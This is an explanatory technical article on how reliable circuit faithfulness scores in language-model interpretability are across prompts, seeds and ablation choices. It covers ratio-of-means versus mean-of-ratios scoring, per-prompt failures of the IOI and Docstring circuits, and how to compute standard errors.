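# How far circuit faithfulness scores can be trusted across prompts, seeds and dataset variants

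## Circuits, faithfulness scores and why the scores vary

A language model such as GPT-2 small, the model that circuit studies use most often, is a network of components arranged in layers. Some are attention heads, which move information between word positions, and others are MLPs, small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so each one has a connection, or edge, to every component downstream of it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP. An attention head has three separate inputs, called query, key and value, and if connections to each input are counted separately, the model has 32,491 edges. The model converts the final total into a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next word.

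Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithms a neural network has learned. They often assume that a single behaviour depends on a small part of the network. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. To support that claim, they need to show that the circuit alone does roughly what the full model does. The usual evidence is a faithfulness score, which is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when the experimenter switches off everything outside the circuit. A score of 1, or 100%, is a perfect match. Most published scores are a single average over one set of prompts, so they don't show what score another set, or another run of the search for the circuit, would have given.

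### The indirect object task

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One way to solve it is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does much the same. Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others act at the end of the sentence to steer attention away from "John", and another group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, each at particular word positions, which make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs in the model.

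They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". A positive value means the model prefers "Mary". Their prompts came from 15 templates, sentence frames whose slots take randomly chosen names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, the full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the average was 0.46 (13%) lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Later work on faithfulness repeatedly refers to this 87% figure.

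### Switching off the rest of the model

Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the vector of numbers it outputs) with a value that carries no information about the case being tested. Wang and colleagues rejected zero as the replacement because later components may rely on the activation's average value as a constant. Setting the activation to zero can then damage the model even if the component does nothing for the task. The usual alternatives take their replacement values from other prompts.

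One of them is resample ablation, which replaces an activation with the one that the same component has on another prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, pair every clean prompt, which calls for the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, a near-copy in which the right answer changes or disappears. For IOI they change the second "John" to a third name:

- Clean: When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to
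- Corrupted: When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to

Nothing in the corrupted sentence favours "Mary" over "John". The experimenter first runs the model on it and stores what every component puts out. Then comes a run on the clean sentence in which each edge outside the circuit delivers the stored output in place of the current one. In symbols, a component receives the sum, over all earlier components u, of

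i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u)

where i is 1 if the edge from u belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, z(u) is the output of u in the present run, and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted sentence. The value z(u) need not equal the output on an undisturbed clean run, since u may itself have received corrupted input further up. With every edge in the circuit the procedure is an ordinary clean run, and with none it is an ordinary corrupted run. The last step is to read off the logits for "Mary" and "John" and subtract.

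Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts use the same templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". For each head and word position, they averaged the head's output over the reference prompts that share a template, then replaced the head's output with that average while the model ran on the clean sentence. The average keeps what those reference prompts have in common, such as the presence of a name at that position, and loses what varies among them. They did not average over the IOI prompts themselves because every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average would have preserved the repetition that the circuit is supposed to detect.

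The choice of replacement changes what the circuit has to do. In the sentence with Sally, "John" and "Mary" both remain, so edges outside the circuit still carry both names, and the circuit only has to supply which one occurs twice. An average over random three-name prompts carries neither name, so the circuit has to supply the names as well. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore treat the corrupted input as largely defining the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, extend the point to zero ablation, which they recommend for finding a circuit that includes the mechanism that decides to output a name at all.

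Researchers have not settled on which replacement is best. Hanna and colleagues expected mean and resample ablation to give similar results, but Miller and colleagues found that resample ablation gave the IOI circuit lower scores, at least when they ablated whole components. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation while acknowledging the main objections to it: an average can put the model in a state that no real prompt produces, its effect on performance is hard to predict, and it removes variation the model may depend on. The argument for mean ablation is that it yields much more complete circuits.

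### From logits to a score

Write m(G) for the average logit difference of the full model and m(C) for the average when only the circuit is intact. The simpler of the two common formulas is their ratio:

faithfulness = m(C) / m(G)

The IOI figure of 87% has this form. The other formula subtracts a baseline. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

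where ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. In their version, with mean ablation, m(∅) is what the model achieves when it has information about the task but none about the particular input. Under resample ablation m(∅) is simply the result on the corrupted prompts. A score of 0 then means that the circuit does no better than this baseline.

The ratio and the corrected score nearly agree when the empty circuit's logit difference is close to zero. This happens in IOI, where a corrupted prompt leaves the two names about equally likely. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit 3.0 and the empty circuit 0.2. The ratio is then 0.75 and the corrected score 0.74. The two scores can differ much more in subject-verb agreement, where the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which requires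 the opposite verb. Suppose the full model's logit difference between "are" and "is" is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −4.0 on the corrupted one, which makes the baseline −4.0. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 then scores 0 on the ratio and 0.5 on the corrected formula. A score of "50% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the corruption used.

Neither formula confines the score to between 0 and 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. Scores can exceed 1 because models contain components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small, and a circuit that leaves them out can favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Such a circuit performs better but describes the model less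 accurately. A negative score on the simple ratio means the circuit favors the wrong answer where the full model favors the right one.

The same construction turns up wherever researchers replace part of a model and ask how much performance survives. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features, and a common test of them is "loss recovered", which *SAEBench* (2025) defines as

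(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next word. H* is the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation, H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it, and H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes the quantity as 1 minus a ratio of two increases in loss, which is equivalent. Loss goes down as a model improves, so the numerator and the denominator are normally both negative and the signs cancel. *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a network, also uses a percentage of loss recovered. Its appendix, as quoted in *interpretability science*, describes the percentage as "not very meaningful as a fraction" and more of an aid to comparison. The same caution applies to faithfulness scores, so a score of 87% does not mean that the circuit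 accounts for 87% of the model's mechanism.

Some faithfulness scores do not have this form. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the term for the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is best at 0. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and that they use it both to find the components that help performance and to find all the components that matter, including harmful ones. Their benchmark has a separate measure for each purpose. It computes the baseline-corrected score at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots a curve. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform better, and the area between the curve and 1 grows with any departure from the model in either direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP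 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopts both measures.

### What the score estimates

The prompts in a test set stand in for a population, and researchers want the average over that population. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) accordingly writes the baseline-corrected formula as a ratio of two expectations over a dataset. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) explain the statistical reasoning for a related quantity, the importance of a single edge. The target is an expected value over a joint distribution of clean and corrupted prompts, which has to be estimated from a finite dataset because the whole distribution is unavailable. The same reasoning applies to faithfulness, so the target depends on how the clean prompts are corrupted as well as on the population they come from.

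Researchers seldom define the population of prompts they are sampling from. IOI is one of the better cases because Wang and colleagues published their generator, which combines 15 templates, two orders for the names, a list of 100 first names and a short list of common words for places and objects. It can produce tens of millions of sentences, all built from those 15 templates. Most readers are interested in the claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in this way, which also covers English sentences that fit none of the templates. Mueller and colleagues go a little further with a private test set whose names and objects do not occur in their public data.

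### What can change the score

| What changes | How it affects the score | Does the circuit change? |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Other names, places and objects give other logit differences | No |
| Template or dataset variant | Wording and word order alter what the model has to do | Only if the researcher repeats the search |
| Reference set, or draw of corrupted prompts | It supplies the replacement activations | Only if the search uses it too |
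| Discovery set | It determines which edges the search keeps | Yes |
| Random seeds | They drive prompt generation, the pairing of clean with corrupted prompts, and some search methods | Sometimes |
| Researcher's settings | They determine what to ablate, with what, and how to measure the result | If they apply to the search |

The reference set is easy to overlook because it produces no results of its own. Miller and colleagues count only about seven prompts per template behind the averages used for the 87% figure. Resample ablation has a similar element of chance, in which corrupted sentence is paired with each clean one.

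A different discovery set may lead the search to a different circuit, and a circuit may fit the prompts used to find it better than it fits others. Marks and colleagues therefore scored their circuits on held-out data. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because components in the earliest layers tend to respond to specific words and the held-out prompts did not always contain the words used in the search. The starting layer is another setting that may affect the score.

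A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. Miller and colleagues list six choices for the ablation alone: how finely to divide the model into parts, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, what value to substitute, at which word positions, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it in a corrupted run, and whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement. The output measure is a seventh choice. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. The median score of the IOI circuit rises well above 100% when edges are ablated instead of whole heads. Averaging the logit differences and then dividing also gives a different score from dividing for each prompt and then averaging.

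### Random error, bias and real differences

Random error comes from chance in which prompts are sampled. Another sample of names from the same generator would have given a slightly different average. For independent prompts, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many.

Bias is error that adding more test prompts does not reduce. Scoring a circuit on the prompts used to discover it probably biases the score, as does using a small reference set. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rises steadily with the number of reference prompts averaged, so a small reference set lowers the score however many test prompts there are. But bias is defined relative to a target, so a disagreement between mean and resample ablation does not mean that one of them is biased. They may be measuring performance on two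 different tasks.

The third cause of variation is real difference between prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is the same on every prompt, and a circuit recovers 140% of it on half of the prompts and 34% on the other half, for an average of 87%. Testing more prompts would estimate that average more precisely, but the circuit would still not recover 87% on any of them. This kind of spread can come from the model rather than the measurement. Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects of individual edges exactly for each prompt, with no approximation that could add noise, and the effects still varied widely between prompts.

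The same source of variation, such as the template, can fall under any of these headings, depending on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a circuit explains the model's behaviour on fifteen given frames, then differences between the frames are real differences, and an honest report gives each frame's score separately. If the claim is about English sentences in general, the fifteen frames are only a sample, and the random error from having so few shrinks only with more frames, however many names the researcher runs through the existing ones. If the researcher also picked the frames because the model does well on them, the score may be biased for English in general, and adding more frames picked in the same way would not remove the bias.

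## What an average over prompts can hide

Scoring a circuit produces two numbers for each test prompt, the full model's logit difference and the circuit's. Researchers reduce these pairs to a single score by averaging and dividing, and the order of those steps can change the score a great deal. In either order, prompts where the circuit's logit difference is too large can offset prompts where it is too small or favors the wrong answer.

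### Averaging first or dividing first

Write gᵢ for the full model's logit difference on prompt i, cᵢ for the circuit's, and n for the number of prompts. To keep the formulas short, suppose the empty circuit's logit difference is zero, which is nearly true in IOI. The two possible scores are

ratio of means = (c₁ + … + cₙ) / (g₁ + … + gₙ)

mean of ratios = (c₁/g₁ + … + cₙ/gₙ) / n

In a hypothetical example with five prompts, the model's logit differences are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6, 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 and 1.1. The totals are 16.1 and 15.5, so the ratio of means is 96%. The per-prompt ratios are 90% on the first four prompts and 1,100% on the fifth, so their mean is 292% and their median is 90%. The fifth ratio is so large because the model's logits for the two names are almost equal on that prompt, and dividing by 0.1 turns a one-logit gap between the circuit and the model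 into 1,100%.

The ratio of means is itself an average of the separate ratios, but a weighted one, in which each prompt's weight is its share of the model's total, gᵢ / (g₁ + … + gₙ). The fifth prompt has a weight of 0.6% there and adds 7 points to the score. In the mean of ratios it has a weight of 20% and adds 220 points. In general,

mean of ratios − ratio of means = −cov(g, c/g) / mean(g)

where cov is the covariance over the prompts. Dividing first therefore gives the higher score whenever the circuit recovers a larger share on prompts where the model's own preference is weak.

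The IOI circuit's faithfulness score depends on whether averaging or dividing comes first. Wang and colleagues got 87% by averaging logit differences over prompts, then dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. Miller and colleagues computed the score both ways and got substantially higher percentages when they divided for each prompt before averaging. The circuit must therefore recover a larger share of the logit difference on the prompts where GPT-2 small's own logit difference is smallest.

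Researchers use both formulas. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic and check it, divides before averaging. Its search starts with the 100 highest-scoring edges and adds 20 at a time until the mean of ratios is between 99% and 101%. Such a narrow range is risky with this formula because a single prompt like the fifth one above can move the average into or out of it. The risk depends on how many such prompts the dataset contains.

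Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) recommend averaging over prompts before dividing, which gives a ratio of means, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Their first reason is that this matches how most search methods work. Those methods score an edge by its average importance over the prompts, which amounts to explaining the model's summed behaviour, and the ratio of means measures how much of that sum the circuit recovers. They concede that a search could also weight each prompt by the inverse of the model's logit difference, so this reason isn't decisive. Their second reason is that a few prompts with tiny denominators can dominate the mean of ratios, while the ratio of means is less affected by errors on those prompts.

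The ratio of means can also mislead, because positive and negative logit differences cancel in the average. If the model has a logit difference of 4 on half the prompts and −3.9 on the other half, its average is 0.05, and a circuit with a logit difference of 1 on every prompt scores 2,000%. This can happen on a hard task, but not on one the model nearly always gets right.

### Gaps that cancel

Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of ten prompts, and the circuit's is 5 on eight of them and −2 on the other two. The circuit's average is 3.6, so it scores 90% with either formula, because the denominators are all equal. But on two of the ten prompts, the circuit favors the wrong name where the model strongly favors the right one. The eight overshoots add 8 logits and the two failures subtract 12, so the score reflects only the net loss of 4 out of 40.

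Cancellation also inflates the five-prompt circuit's score. The circuit overshoots by one logit on the last prompt, which offsets more than half of the 1.6 logits it loses on the other four. Its overall score is therefore 96%, even though it recovers only 90% on each prompt where the model has a clear preference.

The remedy is to remove the sign before averaging. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) gives as an example the average over prompts of

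|s(M) − s(C)|ᵏ, with k = 1 or 2

where s(M) and s(C) are the scores of the model and the circuit on one prompt. Lower is better, and k = 2 penalises large gaps more heavily. The result is in logits (or squared logits). Dividing the average absolute gap by the model's average logit difference turns it into a percentage without dividing on any single prompt.

*Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a single prompt, caps the score instead. Its measure, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness, is

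1 − min( |(g − c) / (g − g′)|, 1 )

where g′ is the model's result on the corrupted prompt. Overshoot and undershoot cost the same, and the score stays between 0 and 1. The formula still divides by the difference the clean prompt makes to the model, so the last of the five prompts above scores 0, the same as a complete failure, for a gap of one logit.

| Summary | Five prompts | Ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
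| Ratio of means | 96% | 90% |
| Mean of ratios | 292% | 90% |
| Median ratio | 90% | 125% |
| Average capped score | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Average absolute gap | 0.52 logits | 2.0 logits |
| The same, divided by the model's average | 16% | 50% |
| Changed answers | 0 of 5 | 2 of 10 |

The two circuits have similar ratios of means, but their average absolute gaps differ by a factor of about four. Only the count of changed answers shows that one of them sometimes names the wrong person.

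### The spread that Miller and colleagues measured

Miller and colleagues gave the first systematic evidence that real circuits vary this much from prompt to prompt. They kept the ablation method fixed, using mean ablation of whole heads much as Wang and colleagues had, and measured the percentage of the logit difference that the IOI circuit recovers on each prompt. The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the prompts, reached 50 percentage points. A few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

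They also found a wide spread in a second circuit. The Docstring task gives a small four-layer model a Python function followed by a partly written description of its arguments, and the model has to name the next argument. The probability that the circuit gives to the right name varied widely between prompts. This measure involves no division, so tiny denominators can't be responsible. But the model's own probability may vary as well, and a circuit that matched it exactly would show the same spread. The Docstring result is therefore weaker evidence of a mismatch between circuit and model than it first appears.

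From these results they argue that a good circuit's faithfulness should have low variance across the task's prompts, as well as an average near 100%. If some prompts score far above 100% and others below 0%, selecting a circuit by its average partly means selecting it because its errors cancel out. The ten-prompt circuit above is an example. They note that the published explanation of IOI does not account for this variation, and encourage researchers to evaluate circuits in the worst case as well as the average case.

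Low variance alone doesn't show that a circuit is faithful, since a circuit that recovers exactly half of the logit difference on every prompt has zero variance. It also matters which quantity varies, because a single prompt with a tiny denominator can make the variance of the ratio enormous. Wu and colleagues start from this fact in the reply they published two years later.

### The argument that the spread is benign

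Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − faithfulness|, so 0 is best. They use the baseline-corrected formula, in which the effect of the model or circuit on a prompt is how much its output measure changes between the corrupted and clean prompts. For IOI, the output measure is the logit difference. For subject-verb agreement, it is the total probability of verbs with the correct grammatical number minus the total probability of verbs with the wrong one.

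The spread remained when the researchers searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, always with the same target number of edges, so it doesn't arise only because a circuit chosen for its average over many prompts suits some of them better than others. The running example is GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", with a target of 826 edges. Most of these prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one, sample 78, reached 20 even though its circuit came from a search on that prompt.

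The unfaithfulness of sample 78's circuit also jumped from 0.267 with 31 edges to around 80 with more edges, although adding edges ought to bring a circuit closer to the model. Wu and colleagues explain that a score on one prompt compares the circuit and the model at a single point. A small circuit may compute something quite unlike the model and happen to agree with it there, and a larger circuit may resemble the model better over the whole task but differ from it at that point.

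Wu and colleagues define pessimistic unfaithfulness to remove such lucky agreements. For a given circuit size, it is the worst unfaithfulness found at any larger size tested. At 31 edges, sample 78 has an ordinary unfaithfulness of 0.267 and a pessimistic one of around 80. The pessimistic measure makes trends across many prompts easier to see, but it is less useful for judging one circuit because it reflects the faults of larger circuits that the researcher isn't proposing. Wu and colleagues checked that the ordinary measure generally gives the same trends, with more noise.

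The main evidence comes from two rank correlations. Prompts on which the model's effect is small tend to have high pessimistic unfaithfulness, but they also tend to have small absolute gaps between the circuit's output and the model's. Unfaithfulness is this gap divided by the model's effect, so the extreme scores come from dividing by a small number. Sample 78 fits this. A difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 2, and an unfaithfulness of 80 is only possible if the model's effect on that prompt was 0.025 or less.

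The same arithmetic applies to the IOI outliers. A circuit with an ordinary logit difference of 3 on some prompt can score 20,000% only if the model's logit difference on that prompt is 0.015.

Circuits of equal size do worse, relative to the effect, on prompts where the effect is small. Wu and colleagues call the mechanism behind this selective contribution scaling and explain it in four steps.

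1. Their search method scores every edge by its estimated contribution to the change in output as the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. For any set of edges through which the whole signal has to pass, the scores add up to the model's effect. A prompt with a larger effect must therefore have larger contributions somewhere.
2. They rank the edges for each prompt by the size of their scores, convert the scores into shares of the total, and compute the average rank weighted by share. A low value means that a few edges hold most of the total, and a high value means that many minor edges hold a good part of it.
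3. This value is higher on prompts with a small effect. So when the effect grows from one prompt to another, the contributions of the important edges grow a great deal and those of the minor edges only a little.
4. A circuit with a fixed number of edges consists roughly of the most important ones. On a prompt with a small effect it contains a smaller share of the total, and a smaller share goes with higher unfaithfulness.

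Suppose the important edges contribute 9 units on one prompt and 1 unit on another, while the minor edges contribute 1 unit on both. A circuit of the important edges contains 90% of the total on the first prompt and 50% on the second, although it leaves out 1 unit both times.

This explains the trend but not, by itself, the extremes. Leaving out half of the total gives an unfaithfulness of 0.5. An unfaithfulness of 20 means that the circuit's effect is 21 times the model's, or 19 times as large in the opposite direction. In either case, the edges outside the circuit must nearly cancel the effect of those inside it in the full model. The circuit therefore leaves out something that matters for that prompt, even if the effects are small in absolute terms. Because the definition takes an absolute value, the score also hides whether the circuit overshot or reversed the answer.

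Wu and colleagues checked the correlations on three tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than, described below), two small models (GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M) and a range of circuit sizes. The direction was mostly consistent, but many of the correlations were not statistically significant. They attribute this to templates where the circuit is already faithful on nearly all prompts, which leaves little variation to explain. For the correlation between the effect and the undivided gap, they dropped the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of effects, because on greater-than the gap rises with the effect and then falls. This exclusion doesn't weaken the claim about small effects, but the reported correlation leaves out the prompts on which the model most strongly favors one answer.

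### Failures where the model is confident

Wu and colleagues' account convincingly explains the outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. It does not explain the ten-prompt circuit's two failures, because the model's effect there is 4 logits on every prompt and the failures are gaps of 6 logits. It also doesn't easily explain the interquartile range that Miller and colleagues reported, since a handful of extreme prompts can't widen the middle half of the data. At the model's average logit difference of 3.56, 50 percentage points correspond to about 1.8 logits, so the circuit and the model do differ in how strongly they prefer the right name, though seldom in which name they prefer.

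In the same work, Wu and colleagues report a circuit that reverses the model's preference on a different prompt. They found the circuit on one agreement prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", and tested it on another, "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verbs by 0.12 in probability and that prompt's own circuit favoured them by 0.07, while the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong verbs by 0.22. The prompts have different templates, so the case mainly bears on template effects, which a later section covers. Still, the gap between the full model and the first prompt's circuit is 0.34 before any division, so it is not an artefact of the denominator.

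uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked directly for the worst cases and used a measure with no denominator, the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions over all possible next words. They tested the IOI and Docstring circuits and a circuit for greater-than, in which GPT-2 small completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and should give a number above 94. For each task they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts and scored all one million pairs under resample ablation.

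| KL divergence | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 95th percentile | 7.99 | 6.66 | 3.77 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model strongly preferred "Tiffany", with a logit of 19.6, to "Sean", with 13.9, a difference of 5.7. The circuit's top answer was "them". The corrupted prompt in that pair had three different people, Samuel, Adam and Daniel, and "them" would complete it naturally. Edges outside the circuit evidently carried enough information from the corrupted prompt to determine the circuit's answer. The circuit's top answer differed from the model's in eight of the ten worst IOI pairs and nine of the ten worst Docstring pairs.

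The greater-than circuit did much better, matching the model's top answer even on its ten worst prompt pairs. Those pairs were predictable, because the clean prompt had a very late year, which leaves few valid answers, and the corrupted prompt had a very early year, which leaves nearly all answers valid. Circuits of this kind therefore do not always have a large spread.

Two features of the experiment make the IOI results look worse than they would in a standard test. First, it measures divergence, which registers the switch to "them", whereas a logit difference between "Tiffany" and "Sean" would not. Second, the corrupted prompts could have a different place and object from the clean ones, while the original test changed only the names. In defence of this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the mechanism Wang and colleagues describe doesn't depend on places or objects, but they also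 repeated the test with the original pairing. The average divergence fell, but the worst IOI pair was now more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. On the worst pairs the circuit failed in the same way as in the ten-prompt example, taking a name from the corrupted prompt or repeating the subject, while the model gave the right name.

The ten worst pairs in a million don't show how common such failures are. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, provide a count. They compare the circuit's answer with the model's answer, choosing among a fixed set of candidates, and they keep the prompts that the model gets right apart from those it gets wrong. A circuit agrees with the model on a wrong answer only if it gives the same wrong answer. Their results include the original IOI and Docstring circuits, and IOI circuits of about 260 edges found by Edge Pruning,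 a method that trains the circuit to match the model's output:

| Circuit and ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, original, mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, original, resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning, resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |
| Docstring, original, mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |

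The Docstring circuit has an almost perfect score but changes 23% of the answers that the model gets right. Some of these are probably close calls, since the model itself is wrong on 35% of the prompts. The Edge Pruning circuits score 1.002 and change 6%. The original IOI circuit changes only one right answer in 200 under mean ablation, so its average hides few wrong names, at least when the choice is between the two people in the sentence.

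The IOI average hides the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts, and on about 85% of those the circuit chose the right one. Correcting a mistake gives the circuit a higher ratio of means than reproducing it. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4 on nine prompts and −1 on a tenth, and the circuit has 3.6 on the nine. The circuit scores 90% if it reproduces the mistake exactly, with −1 on the tenth prompt, and 95% if it corrects the mistake, with +1.

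The near-zero argument might apply here in a different form, because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small gap is enough to change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared wrong answers with right answers that the model had given by an equally narrow margin. On multiple-choice science questions, much of the difference disappeared. In one setting with Llama-3.1 8B, agreement on right answers dropped from 80.0% to 46.7% once the margins matched, below the 54.9% agreement on wrong answers. On IOI, the circuits still reproduced right answers better than wrong ones in every configuration, and on Docstring they did so in most configurations.

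They also showed that the IOI mistakes the circuit fails to reproduce have identifiable causes. They used a search that rewarded reproducing mistakes to choose 63 attention-head outputs at particular word positions, then restored those outputs to the original circuit. On 26,000 fresh prompts, the share of the model's 225 mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reached at most 41%. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reached 20%, so the extra heads do more than make the circuit err more often.

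Those heads carry some information about the object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with its counterpart from a sentence about a "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose mistakes it had newly reproduced. In the published account of the circuit, the object has no such influence. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had earlier hypothesized that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, because "kiss" and "necklace" appeared in six of their ten worst IOI pairs. They did not test this by intervening on the model, and the other four pairs involved a basketball, so a special response to romantic objects is at most part of the explanation.

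### A procedure for finding failing prompts

All of this is cheap to check, because the runs that produce the average already produce the per-prompt results.

1. **Keep the results for each prompt.** Save the model's logit difference on the clean and the corrupted prompt, the circuit's logit difference, and the top answer of each. Record the template, the words in its slots and the corrupted prompt used.

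2. **Plot the gap against the model's effect.** Put the effect on the horizontal axis and the gap, the circuit's logit difference minus the model's, on the vertical one. A circuit that recovers 90% everywhere gives a line that slopes gently downwards. A point near zero effect with a small gap is harmless, whatever its ratio. In the five-prompt example, the extreme ratio becomes a point at an effect of 0.1 and a gap of +1.0. The ten-prompt example has eight points at (4, +1) and two at (4, −6), and the two failures are impossible to miss. Where the corrupted baseline is near zero, as in IOI, any point with a positive effect that lies below the line gap = −effect is a prompt on which the circuit reverses the model's preference.

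3. **Count the changed answers.** Do this separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, and give the number of prompts in each group. Mistakes may be so rare that the second percentage rests on a few dozen prompts. Compare the top answers over the whole vocabulary too, since a comparison of two names would miss a circuit that answers "them".

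4. **Report quantiles of the gap next to the average.** The ratio of means is a reasonable headline figure, provided the average absolute gap accompanies it. For the tails, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the signed gap show how far the circuit undershoots and overshoots. High percentiles of the absolute gap or the KL divergence need enough prompts. The largest of 59 independent results lies above the true 95th percentile with a probability of 95%, but it may lie far above it. To get an upper bound that is probably close, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,300 independent results are necessary for the 95th percentile. For the 99th, about 1,050 are enough for a somewhat looser guarantee. Pairs that reuse the same prompts don't count as independent.

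5. **Find the worst group.** Average the results by template, by slot word and by corrupted prompt, and report the worst template with its number of prompts. The corrupted prompt is worth including because one of them can do a lot of damage: seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs shared a single corrupted function with an argument called "file", and the circuit mostly answered "file". Running the same clean prompts with other corrupted ones shows whether the trouble lies in the clean prompt or in the replacement values.

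6. **Test the worst group again on new prompts.** With enough groups, one of them will look bad by chance. If a template or an object still gives large gaps on prompts that played no part in singling it out, the circuit probably lacks something the model uses there, and the heads or edges that close the gap when restored are the place to look for it.

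## Error bars for the score of a fixed circuit

The per-prompt results that reveal a circuit's failures also show how precise its average score is. If a second researcher scored the same circuit on new prompts from the same source, using the same ablation and formula, the score would differ by chance. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores that repeated sampling would give. The range within about two standard errors of the score is a 95% confidence interval. Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates for circuits.

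The error in a fixed circuit's score comes entirely from the choice of prompts. Evan Miller (2024, not the Miller of "Miller and colleagues"), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a language model's average test score into a part due to the random choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the model's answers. The second part disappears if the tester reads the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer. Faithfulness tests read logits, so a circuit gets the same score every time it runs on the same prompts with the same replacement activations.

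### The standard error of a ratio of means

As before, gᵢ is the full model's logit difference on prompt i, cᵢ is the circuit's, and the empty circuit's is zero. Write ḡ and c̄ for their averages over the n test prompts, and R for the ratio that the whole population of prompts would give. The measured score is c̄/ḡ, and its error is

c̄/ḡ − R = (c̄ − R·ḡ) / ḡ

The numerator is the average of the residuals dᵢ = cᵢ − R·gᵢ. A residual is the difference between the circuit's result on a prompt and the result it would have had by recovering exactly the share R there. The residuals average zero over the population because of how R is defined. For independent prompts, the standard error of their sample average is therefore their standard deviation divided by √n, and dividing by ḡ turns it into the standard error of the score:

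standard error = sd(c − R·g) / (ḡ·√n)

R is unknown, so we use the measured score in its place. Sampling error in the average ḡ only rescales a numerator that is already close to zero, so it hardly matters unless ḡ is small compared with its standard error. The same method works for the baseline-corrected score once we subtract the empty circuit's logit difference on each prompt from both cᵢ and gᵢ.

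Only the scatter of c around R·g contributes to the standard error. If a circuit recovers exactly 87% of the model's logit difference on every prompt, the standard error is zero, even if the model's logit differences range from 1 to 8. Treating c̄ and ḡ as unrelated measurements would make the error bar too wide.

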